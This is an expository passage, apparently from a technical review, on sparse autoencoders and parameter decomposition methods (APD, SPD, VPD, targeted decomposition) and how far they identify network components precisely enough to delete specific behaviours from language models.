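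Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive amounts, so they need two entries for a feature that can point either way. The two entries have opposite directions, so their coherence is 1, and the coherence bound then doesn't guarantee uniqueness even for codes with a single active entry. On the artificial data, these autoencoders reached an average cosine of 0.606 between matched directions. The true amounts were negative half the time, which put them at a disadvantage.

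In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) explains when such pairs of opposite entries appear by studying the ideal solution to the training problem, without the limits of an encoder. If the data vary along a single line and the sparsity penalty is small, the best solution has one entry when the data are at their lowest value more than half the time, and two opposite entries otherwise. A pair of opposite entries may therefore be a single feature that is active more often than the model assumes.

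### Splitting and absorption

Hierarchies cause a more serious problem for anyone who wants to delete a concept. In feature splitting, training a larger dictionary replaces an entry for a broad concept, such as mathematics, with entries for narrower ones, such as geometry and topology. In feature absorption, the broad entry remains but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover. An entry for words that start with S may not activate on "short", because a more specific entry for "short" also encodes its first letter.

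Both can lower the penalty on the total amount in the code. Suppose a network represents every dog with a direction a, and adds a perpendicular direction b for labradors. A labrador is then a + b, and a code with separate entries for "dog" and "labrador" has a total of 2. A single entry along (a + b)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with a total of 1.41. The dictionary that minimizes the penalty therefore has a combined "labrador" entry, and its "dog" entry is active only on other dogs. Deleting the "dog" entry would leave the network's representation of labradors unchanged.

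Dorrell derives a general condition that every optimal pair of entries must satisfy. If θ is the angle between entries i and j, and entry j is sometimes inactive, then −cos θ must lie within the range of

(zⱼ − average of zⱼ) / (average of zⱼ)

over the inputs on which entry i is inactive. Let i be "dog" and j be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, so is "labrador", and the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two entries identical. So an optimal dictionary can't contain separate "dog" and "labrador" entries that follow this hierarchy, whatever the network does. Independent features usually pass, and so do categories that exclude each other, if each is absent at least half the time.

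For the same reason, splitting doesn't stop at any natural level. If two entries are active on one input, a single entry pointing in that input's direction can reconstruct it with less total activation. So with unlimited entries, giving every input its own entry is among the best solutions.

Dorrell checked about 3,700 entries of an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small and found that none of the roughly 14 million pairs broke the condition on the text used for training. Some pairs broke it on French and German text, on code, and when he applied the autoencoder to other layers. This is good evidence that the training objective shapes what sparse autoencoders find. It also means that we can learn little from splitting about whether the network itself has a separate unit for dogs.

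### Do different runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 entries and were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the entries appeared in both runs. Leask and colleagues also found that entries break down into other entries. For example, an entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So even an entry that appeared in every run might not be a smallest unit.

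Researchers have since investigated whether the fault lies with the autoencoders or with the idea of a true dictionary. Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders will find nearly the same dictionary and codes under three conditions: both reconstruct the data accurately, the features occur in varied enough amounts and combinations, and D roughly preserves the length of codes built from the features of any two observed inputs. The last condition is easier to meet than a worst-case bound because it ignores combinations that never occur. The differences between the two autoencoders' dictionaries and codes approach zero as the reconstruction error does.

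Their results on a real language model, Pythia-160M, were much less tidy than those on artificial data:

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between matched directions | Overlap between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, positive amounts only | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Positive and negative amounts | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| The same, with the penalty on D | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
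| The same, with the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative amounts helped, but the five-step encoder, which was nearly perfect on artificial data, gave the least consistent results on Pythia's activations. Nelson and colleagues blame the optimization, since this version also had the lowest reconstruction error. Alternatively, the activations may not come from a sparse dictionary of this size, in which case there may be no single answer to converge on. An error of 0.148 is also far from the limit in which the theorem guarantees agreement.

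Consistency didn't make deletion work better either. In a test that removes a misleading cue from a classifier by setting entries to zero, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.381 and the most consistent one 0.330. The test may favor the ordinary autoencoder, because a zero in that version clearly means that a feature is absent.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tried to make different training runs learn the same features by putting the features in a fixed order. They trained each autoencoder to rebuild the data from its first feature, its first two features, and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. Their theorem shows that if the dictionary is already unique, this training also fixes its order. An editor can use the features in any order, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

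On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the ordered autoencoder's entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.814 with the true features, while the other types scored between 0.479 and 0.502. Separate runs of an ordinary autoencoder agreed more with each other (0.572) than with the true features (0.479), so they shared some of the same mistakes. On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered autoencoder's earliest entries were more consistent between runs than those of comparable designs. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of its 4,096 entries, and its average consistency over all entries was lower than theirs.

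Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for a true dictionary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are built from sparse "atomic" features, and that the amount of each feature can be recovered from the activations. If the features occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the representations exactly must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature still recovers the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should keep these features and add rarer ones.

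Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with typically 1%, and at most 15%, of principal components. This is hard to reconcile with the view that sparse autoencoders find arbitrary directions, at least for common features in these models. However, Peng and colleagues counted a cosine of 0.7, an angle of 46 degrees, as a match. If two directions were that far apart, removing one from an activation would leave about half the squared length of the other.

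Peng and colleagues also found that lost parent features can return. An entry for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when smaller dictionaries could use more entries at a time. This finding and Dorrell's result that wider dictionaries keep splitting features seem to conflict because the two theories allow different dictionaries. Peng and colleagues require the amount of each entry to be recoverable, which rules out a dictionary that contains "dog", "labrador" and a direction for their sum. Dorrell's theory has no such restriction, and it penalizes the total amount in the code.

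Even in their theory, a hierarchy leaves some directions undetermined. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, then for any λ ≥ 0

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ − λd₁)

where feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "labrador". Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs, so their theorem for hierarchies guarantees only when each feature is active, not its direction. That is enough for someone who wants to detect labradors. Someone who wants to delete the "labrador" direction could subtract d₂ or d₂ − λd₁, and the two edits leave different amounts of "dog" behind.

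### From activation features to weights

Suppose the dictionary D for a layer's inputs is known and unique. As in ICA, feature k then contributes to the layer's output along Wdₖ. Turning that contribution into a rank-one component also requires a read direction r that responds to dₖ and to no other feature. If D is square and invertible, row k of D⁻¹ provides one.

If the other features span the whole space, as they usually do under superposition, no such r exists. With the five directions in a plane, an editor might read along d₁ and subtract Wd₁d₁ᵀ from W. This removes feature 1's whole contribution, but it also subtracts 0.31Wd₁ from the output for each neighboring feature active at strength 1 and adds 0.81Wd₁ for each of the other two features active at that strength. A sparse autoencoder avoids some of this interference because its encoder is nonlinear, whereas a fixed change to W still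 applies when feature 1 is absent.

The dictionary also doesn't show which earlier weights produce a feature. One neuron might write all of dₖ into the residual stream, or two neurons that are active on the same inputs might each write half. The activations are the same in both cases, but deleting one neuron's output weights removes the whole feature in the first case and half of it in the second. The dictionary doesn't show which later weights use the feature either. If Wdₖ = 0, the feature has no effect on the output of W, however clearly it appears in the activations. If Wdₖ isn't zero, the feature may still contribute to several behaviors.

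## Decomposing weights by testing what can be ablated

To find out whether a network needs some part of its weights on a given input, an analyst can ablate that part and see whether the output changes. Parameter decomposition uses this test to choose between factorizations. It looks for components with four properties:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- On any one input, the network needs only a few of them.
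- An analyst can switch off the others on that input, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each component is simple, for example a rank-one matrix.

Counting the components needed on each input can settle a choice between decompositions that the weights alone leave open. Suppose the network's output is the output of the earlier two-by-two matrix W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], and the data consist of two inputs, (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1). The row split needs one component on each input, because only unit 1 responds to the first and only unit 2 responds to the second. The column split needs both of its components on the first input and one on the second, while the SVD needs both on each input. The count therefore favors the row split, which needs two components in total, compared with three for the column split and four for the SVD.

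If the data were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column split would win, two to three. So the answer depends on the inputs, as in ICA, but in parameter decomposition it also depends on what the rest of the network does with each component's output.

### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component is a full set of weights for the network, so it can span several layers. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the components with the highest estimates, up to a number the analyst sets in advance, and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest. A penalty also pushes each component toward low rank.

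The researchers tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they already knew. One network compresses five inputs, most of which are usually zero, into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its first matrix maps each input to one of five evenly spaced directions in a plane, so the expected components are the matrix's five columns, one per input. APD found all five, and its components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true columns but were about 11% too short. For a larger network with 40 inputs and ten dimensions, the cosine similarity was 0.996.

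Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, but some components also held part of a second function. Switching off half of the components, none of which were assigned to the current input, usually changed the output only slightly but sometimes caused a large error.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the next version, splits each weight matrix into rank-one components. It trains small auxiliary networks to predict how much of each component the original network can do without on the current input. It then weakens the components by random amounts within those limits and penalizes any change in the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports an average cosine similarity of 1.000 between the learned components and the true columns in both versions of the first network, with lengths that match to within about 1%.

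SPD also gave a different result from APD for the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output in the 100-function network. APD had split this matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD split it into 50, and a single active input made many of them necessary at once. The SPD researchers concluded that the whole matrix is one mechanism of rank 50, and that APD had split it wrongly because the number of active components was badly chosen. They had not known beforehand which result to expect, so they could not check this conclusion against a known answer.

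APD's decomposition had looked sensible, with one component for each function. SPD produces a similar decomposition if the penalty on necessary components is too strong, but it then reconstructs the output less accurately. SPD's results also varied with the random seed in deeper versions of this network.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applies SPD to a two-layer attention model trained to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it. Five of the six matrices reported needed only one component each. The second layer's value matrix, which carries the identity of the copied token, needed 11. Christensen and Smith suggest that one direction isn't enough to tell 128 possible tokens apart.

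### Why every combination has to work

Checking that the necessary components reproduce the output when all the others are off is not enough. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample. For every training input, their decomposition has a component that reproduces the network's output on that input by itself and is declared necessary only there. One more component, supposedly never necessary, makes the total equal the real weights. This decomposition uses one component per input and reproduces every output perfectly, but it is only a lookup table. Someone could build the input-specific components without looking inside the network, so they reveal nothing about how it works.

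The five directions in a plane give a small version of the same trick. Suppose an identity matrix sits in the middle of the five-input network and passes the directions d₁ to d₅ on unchanged. Give each direction its own component dₖdₖᵀ. These five components add up to 2.5 times the identity, so add a leftover part, −1.5 times the identity, to correct the sum. When only feature 1 is active, the results are:

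| What stays on | Output |
|---|---|
| Component 1 alone | d₁ (correct) |
| All five components and the leftover | d₁ (correct) |
| All five components without the leftover | 2.5d₁ |
| Components 1 and 2 | d₁ + 0.31d₂ |

The false decomposition passes both obvious tests and fails only on the intermediate combinations. When the SPD researchers decomposed a network like this, their method returned two components instead of five, and the two summed to the identity.

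Intermediate combinations matter for removal because a removal edit switches off one component and leaves all the others on, including those the current input doesn't need. If a component is unnecessary on every retained input and the condition holds exactly, deleting it has no side effects on those inputs. A decomposition that works only when all the unnecessary components are off at once doesn't guarantee this.

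The condition gives less assurance that the unwanted behavior will disappear. Suppose components A and B can each produce an output alone, and the output is the same when both act. Calling A necessary and B unnecessary then passes every ablation test, but so does the reverse, and deleting either one alone leaves the behavior intact. The SPD paper similarly notes that when a network repairs itself after damage, the output may survive the loss of a component with high causal importance.

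### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues call their own method VPD, for "adversarial parameter decomposition". It learns the rank-one components together with a causal importance function, a separate transformer that reads the activations entering every weight matrix. For each component at each position in the text, this function gives a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The score sets a lower limit on the component's mask, the number that multiplies it:

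m = g + (1 − g)r, where 0 ≤ r ≤ 1

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A score of 1 keeps the component fully on, whatever r is. A score of 0 allows any mask from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.95 allows the component to lose at most 5% of its strength. Any difference between W and the sum of the components goes into a leftover matrix, whose score is always 0. The network then runs with the masked matrices, and training penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far its next-token predictions have moved from the original ones.

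VPD cannot try every combination of r values for thousands of components, so one loss term samples the values at random and another uses an optimizer, the adversary, to search for those that damage the output most. Random sampling alone can miss rare combinations that damage it severely. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out the adversarial term, they found decompositions in which an adversary could make the predictions worse than random guessing.

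These two terms and three others make up the full loss:

| Loss term | What it penalizes | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover size | Squared entries of the leftover matrix | Components that imitate the network with different weights |
| Random masks | Changes in the output under random values of r | Lookup tables, and components that only work because others cancel them |
| Adversarial masks | Changes in the output under the most harmful values of r found | Failures that occur only in rare combinations |
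| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all components and positions | Rotations that make more components necessary |
| Frequency | Frequent use of the same component | Several circuits merged into one component |

The importance term approximates the count of components in use, which favored the row split in the two-by-two example. During training, its exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a simple count. If two components are always necessary together, the term has the same value after any rotation of them, so it can't determine their directions.

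Nor can it separate merged circuits that never act together, since merging them leaves the total importance the same. The frequency term breaks the tie. For a component necessary at s positions in a batch, with every score either 0 or 1, it is proportional to

s log₂(1 + s)

In a batch of 1,024 positions, a merged component that is necessary at 512 of them incurs a penalty of about 4,610. Splitting it into two components, each necessary at 256 positions, lowers the total penalty by 11%, to about 4,100. The ablation tests determine where to split. The first component must be unnecessary on the second circuit's inputs, so it should either read zero there or write something that later layers don't use.

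This saving trades off against the other terms, and the researchers set its weight by hand. They report that too low a weight tends to produce fewer components, each with several roles. They justify the logarithm by arguing that a frequently used component has to be stored more precisely, but they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

### Why the adversary needs limits

Requiring perfect robustness to ablation would rule out some sensible decompositions. Under superposition, circuits that the current input doesn't use each add a little noise to the output, and this noise mostly cancels. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but if an adversary switches off only the negative half, the total is about 5.

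A decomposition could pass such a test only by marking all 10,000 circuits as necessary on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore test robustness with one value of r per component, shared across a whole batch of text. The adversary can't tune these values to the noise on each input, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs. Sharing the values also resembles an actual edit to the weights, which applies the same change on every input.

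They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations people will actually want to perform, and on which data. They also concede that the unused circuits in such a network slightly affect the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful.

### When single components are arbitrary

Some mechanisms need more than one rank-one component. The post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives the example of a network that stores the time of day as an angle in a plane. A "three hours later" mechanism would rotate that plane by 45 degrees. The rotation has rank two, and the network needs both of its rank-one components for every time of day.

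The identity matrix in the toy network has the same property. One way to split it is

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

and there are infinitely many others, all with the same number of necessary components on typical inputs. Deleting the first half would erase whatever part of each feature lies along (1, 1). That would damage most of the five features by different amounts without cleanly removing any of them. The SPD paper says of the 50 components in its rank-50 mechanism that they "need not align with any particular basis". In such cases, as with equal singular values, only the block is identifiable.

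To find blocks, an analyst can group the components that are necessary on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues do this by looking for the shortest description. Whenever the network needs a group, the description has to say which of the k groups it is, at a cost of log₂k bits, and pay a further α for each rank-one component in the group. Merging two equally common components then shortens the description if

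α < c/(1 − c) × (log₂k)/2

where c is the fraction of one component's uses that coincide with the other's. With 10,000 groups, α = 1 merges any pair that coincides more than 13% of the time, while α = 60 requires about 90%. So the boundaries of a block depend on a number that the analyst chooses, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully. Their method also compares components only at the same position in the text. It can miss an attention mechanism whose query and key components act on different tokens.

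### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 components across its 24 attention and MLP matrices. After training, 9,972 were still live, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, each position in the text used 205 of these live components, or 2.1%.

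The ranks of the 24 matrices could add up to as much as 18,432, so there are only about half as many live components as there could be singular components. VPD allows for superposition, but decomposing this model didn't require more live components than dimensions overall.

The components didn't follow the boundaries between attention heads. In the second layer, one query component was necessary on 96.7% of tokens and one key component on 99.8%. In several heads, their interaction was strongest at short distances, as expected of a mechanism for attending to recent tokens. If the two components do form such a mechanism, deleting the head best known for attending to the previous token would remove only part of it.

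The next table gives the model's average prediction loss when the components replace the original matrices, without the leftover. The last column shows what percentage of its original training the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
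| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Causal importance used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the leftover matters little. The fourth is less reassuring, because the model already had a loss of 2.94 after about an eighth of its training. Random masks, which leave the supposedly unnecessary components partly on, do better than switching them all off, so those components must contribute something together, even if each contributes very little alone.

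Adversarial masks did far more damage, and the damage grew with the number of steps the adversary had to improve them:

| Adversarial steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.26 | 40.22 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the adversary can make the model much worse than uniform guessing, using only components that the causal importance function rates as wholly or partly dispensable. An ordinary edit is unlikely to hit on such a combination, but the table shows that low scores don't guarantee that many components can safely be deleted together. An editor has to measure the effect of the planned deletion.

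All of this comes from a small model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) found VPD's components much harder to interpret in larger models.

### Does a larger decomposition split the components?

As dictionaries grow, features split in both sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using a few dictionary entries at a time. VPD should resist splitting because narrow components that overlap would interfere with each other whenever some of the unnecessary ones stayed on. The same problem exposed the false decomposition of the identity matrix.

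Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of components. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live entries grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD, unlike dictionary learning, reaches a natural limit on how many components it uses, even when more are available.

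A second comparison is less convincing. The researchers measured the share of entries in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a large one, where a match meant a cosine above 0.5 between write directions. The share was 57.0% for transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 entries per layer, and 2.7% for the smallest and largest VPD runs. But VPD components from different runs often don't match at all, so the low VPD share could mean either that the components hadn't split or that the two runs had found different ones.

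The comparison with transcoders also shows a benefit of staying inside the original network, as VPD does. Some transcoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions did so better than VPD, but they had learned to work under one particular arrangement. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested the same way, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for their training setup instead of copying what each layer does.

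### Editing with the components

Bushnaq and colleagues changed how the model completes emoticons by editing one component. In an MLP layer, they found six components that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these components with a direction that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces.

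For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" in the same places and leave other predictions unchanged. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and across the rest of the data. Near the emoticons, adapters trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, but this was not true across the rest of the data. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both measures.

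The researchers call this a very preliminary experiment and say that "the example is cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components that dealt only with them. Goodfire, the company where most of the work was done, is more positive in its *Paper Summary*. It describes the side effects as similarly low to those of fine-tuning, though it also mentions a performance gap.

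Even a cleaner result would provide little evidence about deletion, because the edit gave a component a new output instead of removing it. With five similar components still in place, deleting just one might not have removed the response to emoticons. The component's causal importance also determined which tokens counted as emoticons, both for training the adapters and for measuring success. A decomposition could therefore also be used to find examples of a behavior, which an editor could then use to remove that behavior by ordinary training.

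Two other experiments come closer to removing components. In one, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the text "< u , v" and deleted two MLP components that helped it predict the closing ">". Its probability for ">" fell from 54.7% to 15.8% without the first component, 24.3% without the second and 4.6% without both. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols such as ")". This suggests that the two components specify which kind of bracket to close, while the model's general tendency to predict a closing symbol comes from elsewhere.

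Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found two components specific to Bryant's name and one specific to "Woods", all in the first MLP layer. Suppressing the directions for one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport but hardly affected the other sentence. After the edit for Woods, the model still named him when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. So the edit removed the path from athlete to sport but not the one from sport to athlete, and someone who wanted the model to forget the association would have to find both.

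Two sentences are too little data to determine the read directions well, as in the numpy example. Christensen and Smith also point out that when a decomposition covers so little of the model, training can write new computations into the unused components. To discourage this, they replaced only some of the layers at a time during training. They also tested the suppression on 100 synthetic sentences about the same facts to check that it wasn't specific to the original wording.

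### Different runs and the case for many decompositions

If VPD found the only correct set of components, different random starts should lead to the same set. Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs by matching each component with the most similar one from another run and averaging the cosines:

| What they compared | Average best cosine | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
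| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole rank-one components | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD components after grouping | 0.32 | |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | |
| Transcoders trained on the model's predictions | 0.44 | |

The runs agree far more than chance would explain, but far too little for someone editing the weights to treat them as interchangeable. Whole components agree less than their directions do because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their read and write directions. At a cosine of 0.28, two components are 74 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other captures only about 8% of its squared length. Since these are averages, some components may recur almost exactly in every run while others have no counterpart, and an editor would want to know which kind a component is before deleting it.

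The transcoders trained on each layer's output were much more consistent. But they were also the ones that split their features as the dictionary grew, so their consistency doesn't make them a better guide to the network's units.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these figures matter. They suspect there may be a whole space of optimal decompositions, all faithful to the network, rather than a single correct one, because neural networks are highly degenerate, meaning that many different settings of the weights give equally good results. This may be why training finds good solutions so easily. They prefer a faithful decomposition to a consistent one.

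That argument is strictly about different networks, whereas a decomposition divides one fixed set of weights. The two are connected because ablating an unnecessary component changes the weights without affecting the output. The more such changes are possible on each input, the more freedom there may be in choosing components. But this doesn't show that the alternative choices would score equally well on all five loss terms.

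The runs could also differ for less interesting reasons. Training may stop at poor solutions, which is plausible given how badly the decomposition does against a persistent adversary. Or two runs may find the same block but divide it along different axes. Grouping the components should then make the runs much more similar, but it raised their similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the grouping was untuned.

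If many faithful decompositions exist, a realist could count as real whatever they all share, such as the space that a block spans. A component that appears in only some of them would then be a legitimate way to describe the network, but not the unique unit behind a behavior. According to Goodfire's summary, components with the right properties give confidence of having found "real, computational structure", which can be true even if the components aren't unique. If deleting a particular matrix removes a behavior without affecting behavior on the retained data, that is a fact about the network, regardless of which run produced the matrix. A different run might produce a very different matrix that works equally well.

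## Adding constraints from target data and from activations

Decomposing every weight matrix of a model takes a lot of compute, and an editor who wants to remove one behavior will use only a few of the components. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest running their method on a subset of the data to find only the components needed for that subset. But the components are then arbitrary along any direction that those inputs never use, as in the numpy example from the first section.

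Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrate this on the toy network that compresses five inputs into a plane. Its first matrix writes input k along the direction dₖ, so the correct component for input 2 has write direction d₂ and read direction (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). If only input 2 is ever active in the data, a component with read direction (0.7, 1, 0, −0.4, 0) fits equally well. Deleting that component would remove input 2's contribution, but would also subtract 0.7d₂ from the matrix's output whenever input 1 was active at strength 1, and add 0.4d₂ whenever input 4 was active at that strength. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the ordinary method on input 2 alone, it found the right weights for input 2 and arbitrary weights for the other four inputs.

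Too little data can also give the wrong mechanism for the target itself, because training can put new computations into unused components. Christensen and Smith warn that if "Tiger Woods plays golf" is the only example, a few new components in the last layer could write "golf" directly. On more varied text, these components would make the predictions worse, so training would discourage them.

### Targeted decomposition

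The solution of Vigouroux and Sharkey, targeted parameter decomposition, uses two streams of data. The target stream shows the behavior, and the non-target stream is a sample of the model's ordinary training text. Each matrix has a limited number of rank-one components and one catch-all component, which is whatever remains of W after subtracting the others:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + mₙuₙvₙᵀ + m_Δ(W − u₁v₁ᵀ − … − uₙvₙᵀ)

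As in VPD, a causal importance score sets the lowest value each component's mask m can take. On target data, an adversary searches for the most harmful masks and can set m_Δ anywhere from 0 to 1, so the rank-one components have to produce the target outputs without relying on the catch-all. On non-target data, m_Δ is always 1, so everything unrelated to the target can stay in the catch-all and doesn't need to be decomposed.

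The non-target stream constrains the read directions through the penalty on necessary components. When only input 1 is active, the component that reads along (0.7, 1, 0, −0.4, 0) contributes 0.7d₂, and the catch-all supplies the rest of the output. Weakening the component would change the output, so it counts as necessary and raises the penalty. A component that reads along (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) does not raise the penalty here because it reads nothing from input 1.

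With input 2 as the target, the method found one component in each matrix of the toy network. In the first and last matrices, these resembled the components from a full decomposition. In the identity matrix between them, the method found only the slice that maps d₂ to itself, although the whole matrix is one mechanism of rank two. Deleting that slice would also disturb the other four features, because their directions overlap with d₂. Deleting the component in the first matrix would be a better edit. When the target included inputs 1, 2 and 3, the method recovered the full identity matrix.

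Vigouroux and Sharkey also targeted three functions in the network that computes 100 functions, and recovered exactly three components in the matrix that feeds the neurons. Training converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500, and the decomposition needed room for only five components per matrix instead of at least 100.

### Consistency on a language model

A language model has no known set of correct components, so Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether different decompositions agreed. They used the four-layer model from the VPD experiments, with "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as the target.

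Two runs from different random starts agreed well, especially on the read directions, but less on the write directions in the query and key matrices. The agreement is encouraging, but this problem is much easier than a full decomposition. Both prompts have three tokens and start with the same one, so together they produce only five different activation vectors at any matrix. Five components per matrix are always enough to reproduce what the matrix does to those vectors.

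The researchers then decomposed the model separately for each prompt. Of the 77 components in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones: 18 only in numpy, 19 only in pandas and 32 in both. So most of the components don't depend on which prompts the analyst grouped together.

These components may still not be elementary. The same two prompts activate 1,708 components in the full decomposition, about 22 times as many. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to merging. If two components always act together on the target data, and one reading is always twice the other, their combined output always points in the same direction, so a single component can replace both. More varied target data would separate them, so an editor's choice of data partly determines how fine the components are.

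Merging is one of five reasons they give for why decompositions can differ. The other four are:

- The components may produce the right outputs by a different computation from the network's own. The adversarial masks should prevent this.
- Components that communicate with each other may drift together. For example, a query component and a key component can both rotate and still match. The masks should limit this too, because a weakened key component still has to work with the original query matrix, but the poorer agreement in those matrices suggests that some drift remains.
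- A mechanism may have a rank above one, in which case only the sum of its components is determined.
- Training may stop before the decomposition has converged.

Components that compute the answer differently from the network are the most dangerous for someone editing the network, because deleting them could damage the weights and leave the real mechanism in place.

### A larger target

Vigouroux and Sharkey next targeted CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and gave 1,638 components. When they ran the model with only these components, its predictions diverged from the original model's by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

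The components clearly specialize in CSS, but they don't reproduce the model's behavior on CSS very closely. When two tokens are equally likely, a divergence of 0.6 corresponds to raising the probability of one from 50% to about 92%.

Deleting all 1,638 components would affect more than CSS, since many are also active on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for components that were often active on CSS but rarely elsewhere. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and another helped predict units such as "px" after a number. Deleting such a component made the model worse at CSS but did not change its performance on other languages. These deletions are good examples of selective damage, though each removes only a small part of the model's ability to write CSS.

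The decomposition may also have missed some of that ability. If two mechanisms do the same job, the penalty on necessary components favors keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all, where an editor wouldn't find it. To look for hidden duplicates, Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted each component from the full model and from a reduced model made only of the active components. They flagged a component if deleting it raised the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model but by more than 0.2 in the reduced one, since something in the full model had probably compensated for the loss.

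The test flagged many components in a small network built to have duplicates. The network copied a number through two attention layers, and either layer was enough on its own because training had randomly switched off one or the other. The test also flagged some components in the CSS decomposition, but it found no clear sign of duplicates among the numpy and pandas components. The CSS flags are a warning that the decomposition may be missing something. The lack of flags for numpy and pandas is only weak evidence that nothing is missing there, because the test is informative for only a small share of components.

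### Removing and swapping two completions

The numpy and pandas removal in the first section used a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. The targeted decomposition found 248 components. Some were active only on the numpy prompt, some only on the pandas prompt, and the rest on both.

Deleting the components specific to one prompt completely suppressed its completion. The researchers checked for side effects on more than 100,000 tokens of ordinary text that didn't contain the target prompts, far more than the 100 sentences in Christensen and Smith's check. The divergence on this text stayed below 0.01. A divergence of 0.01 would move one of two equally likely tokens from 50% to about 57%. In the naive decomposition, which was trained on the two prompts alone, deleting any one component had heavy side effects.

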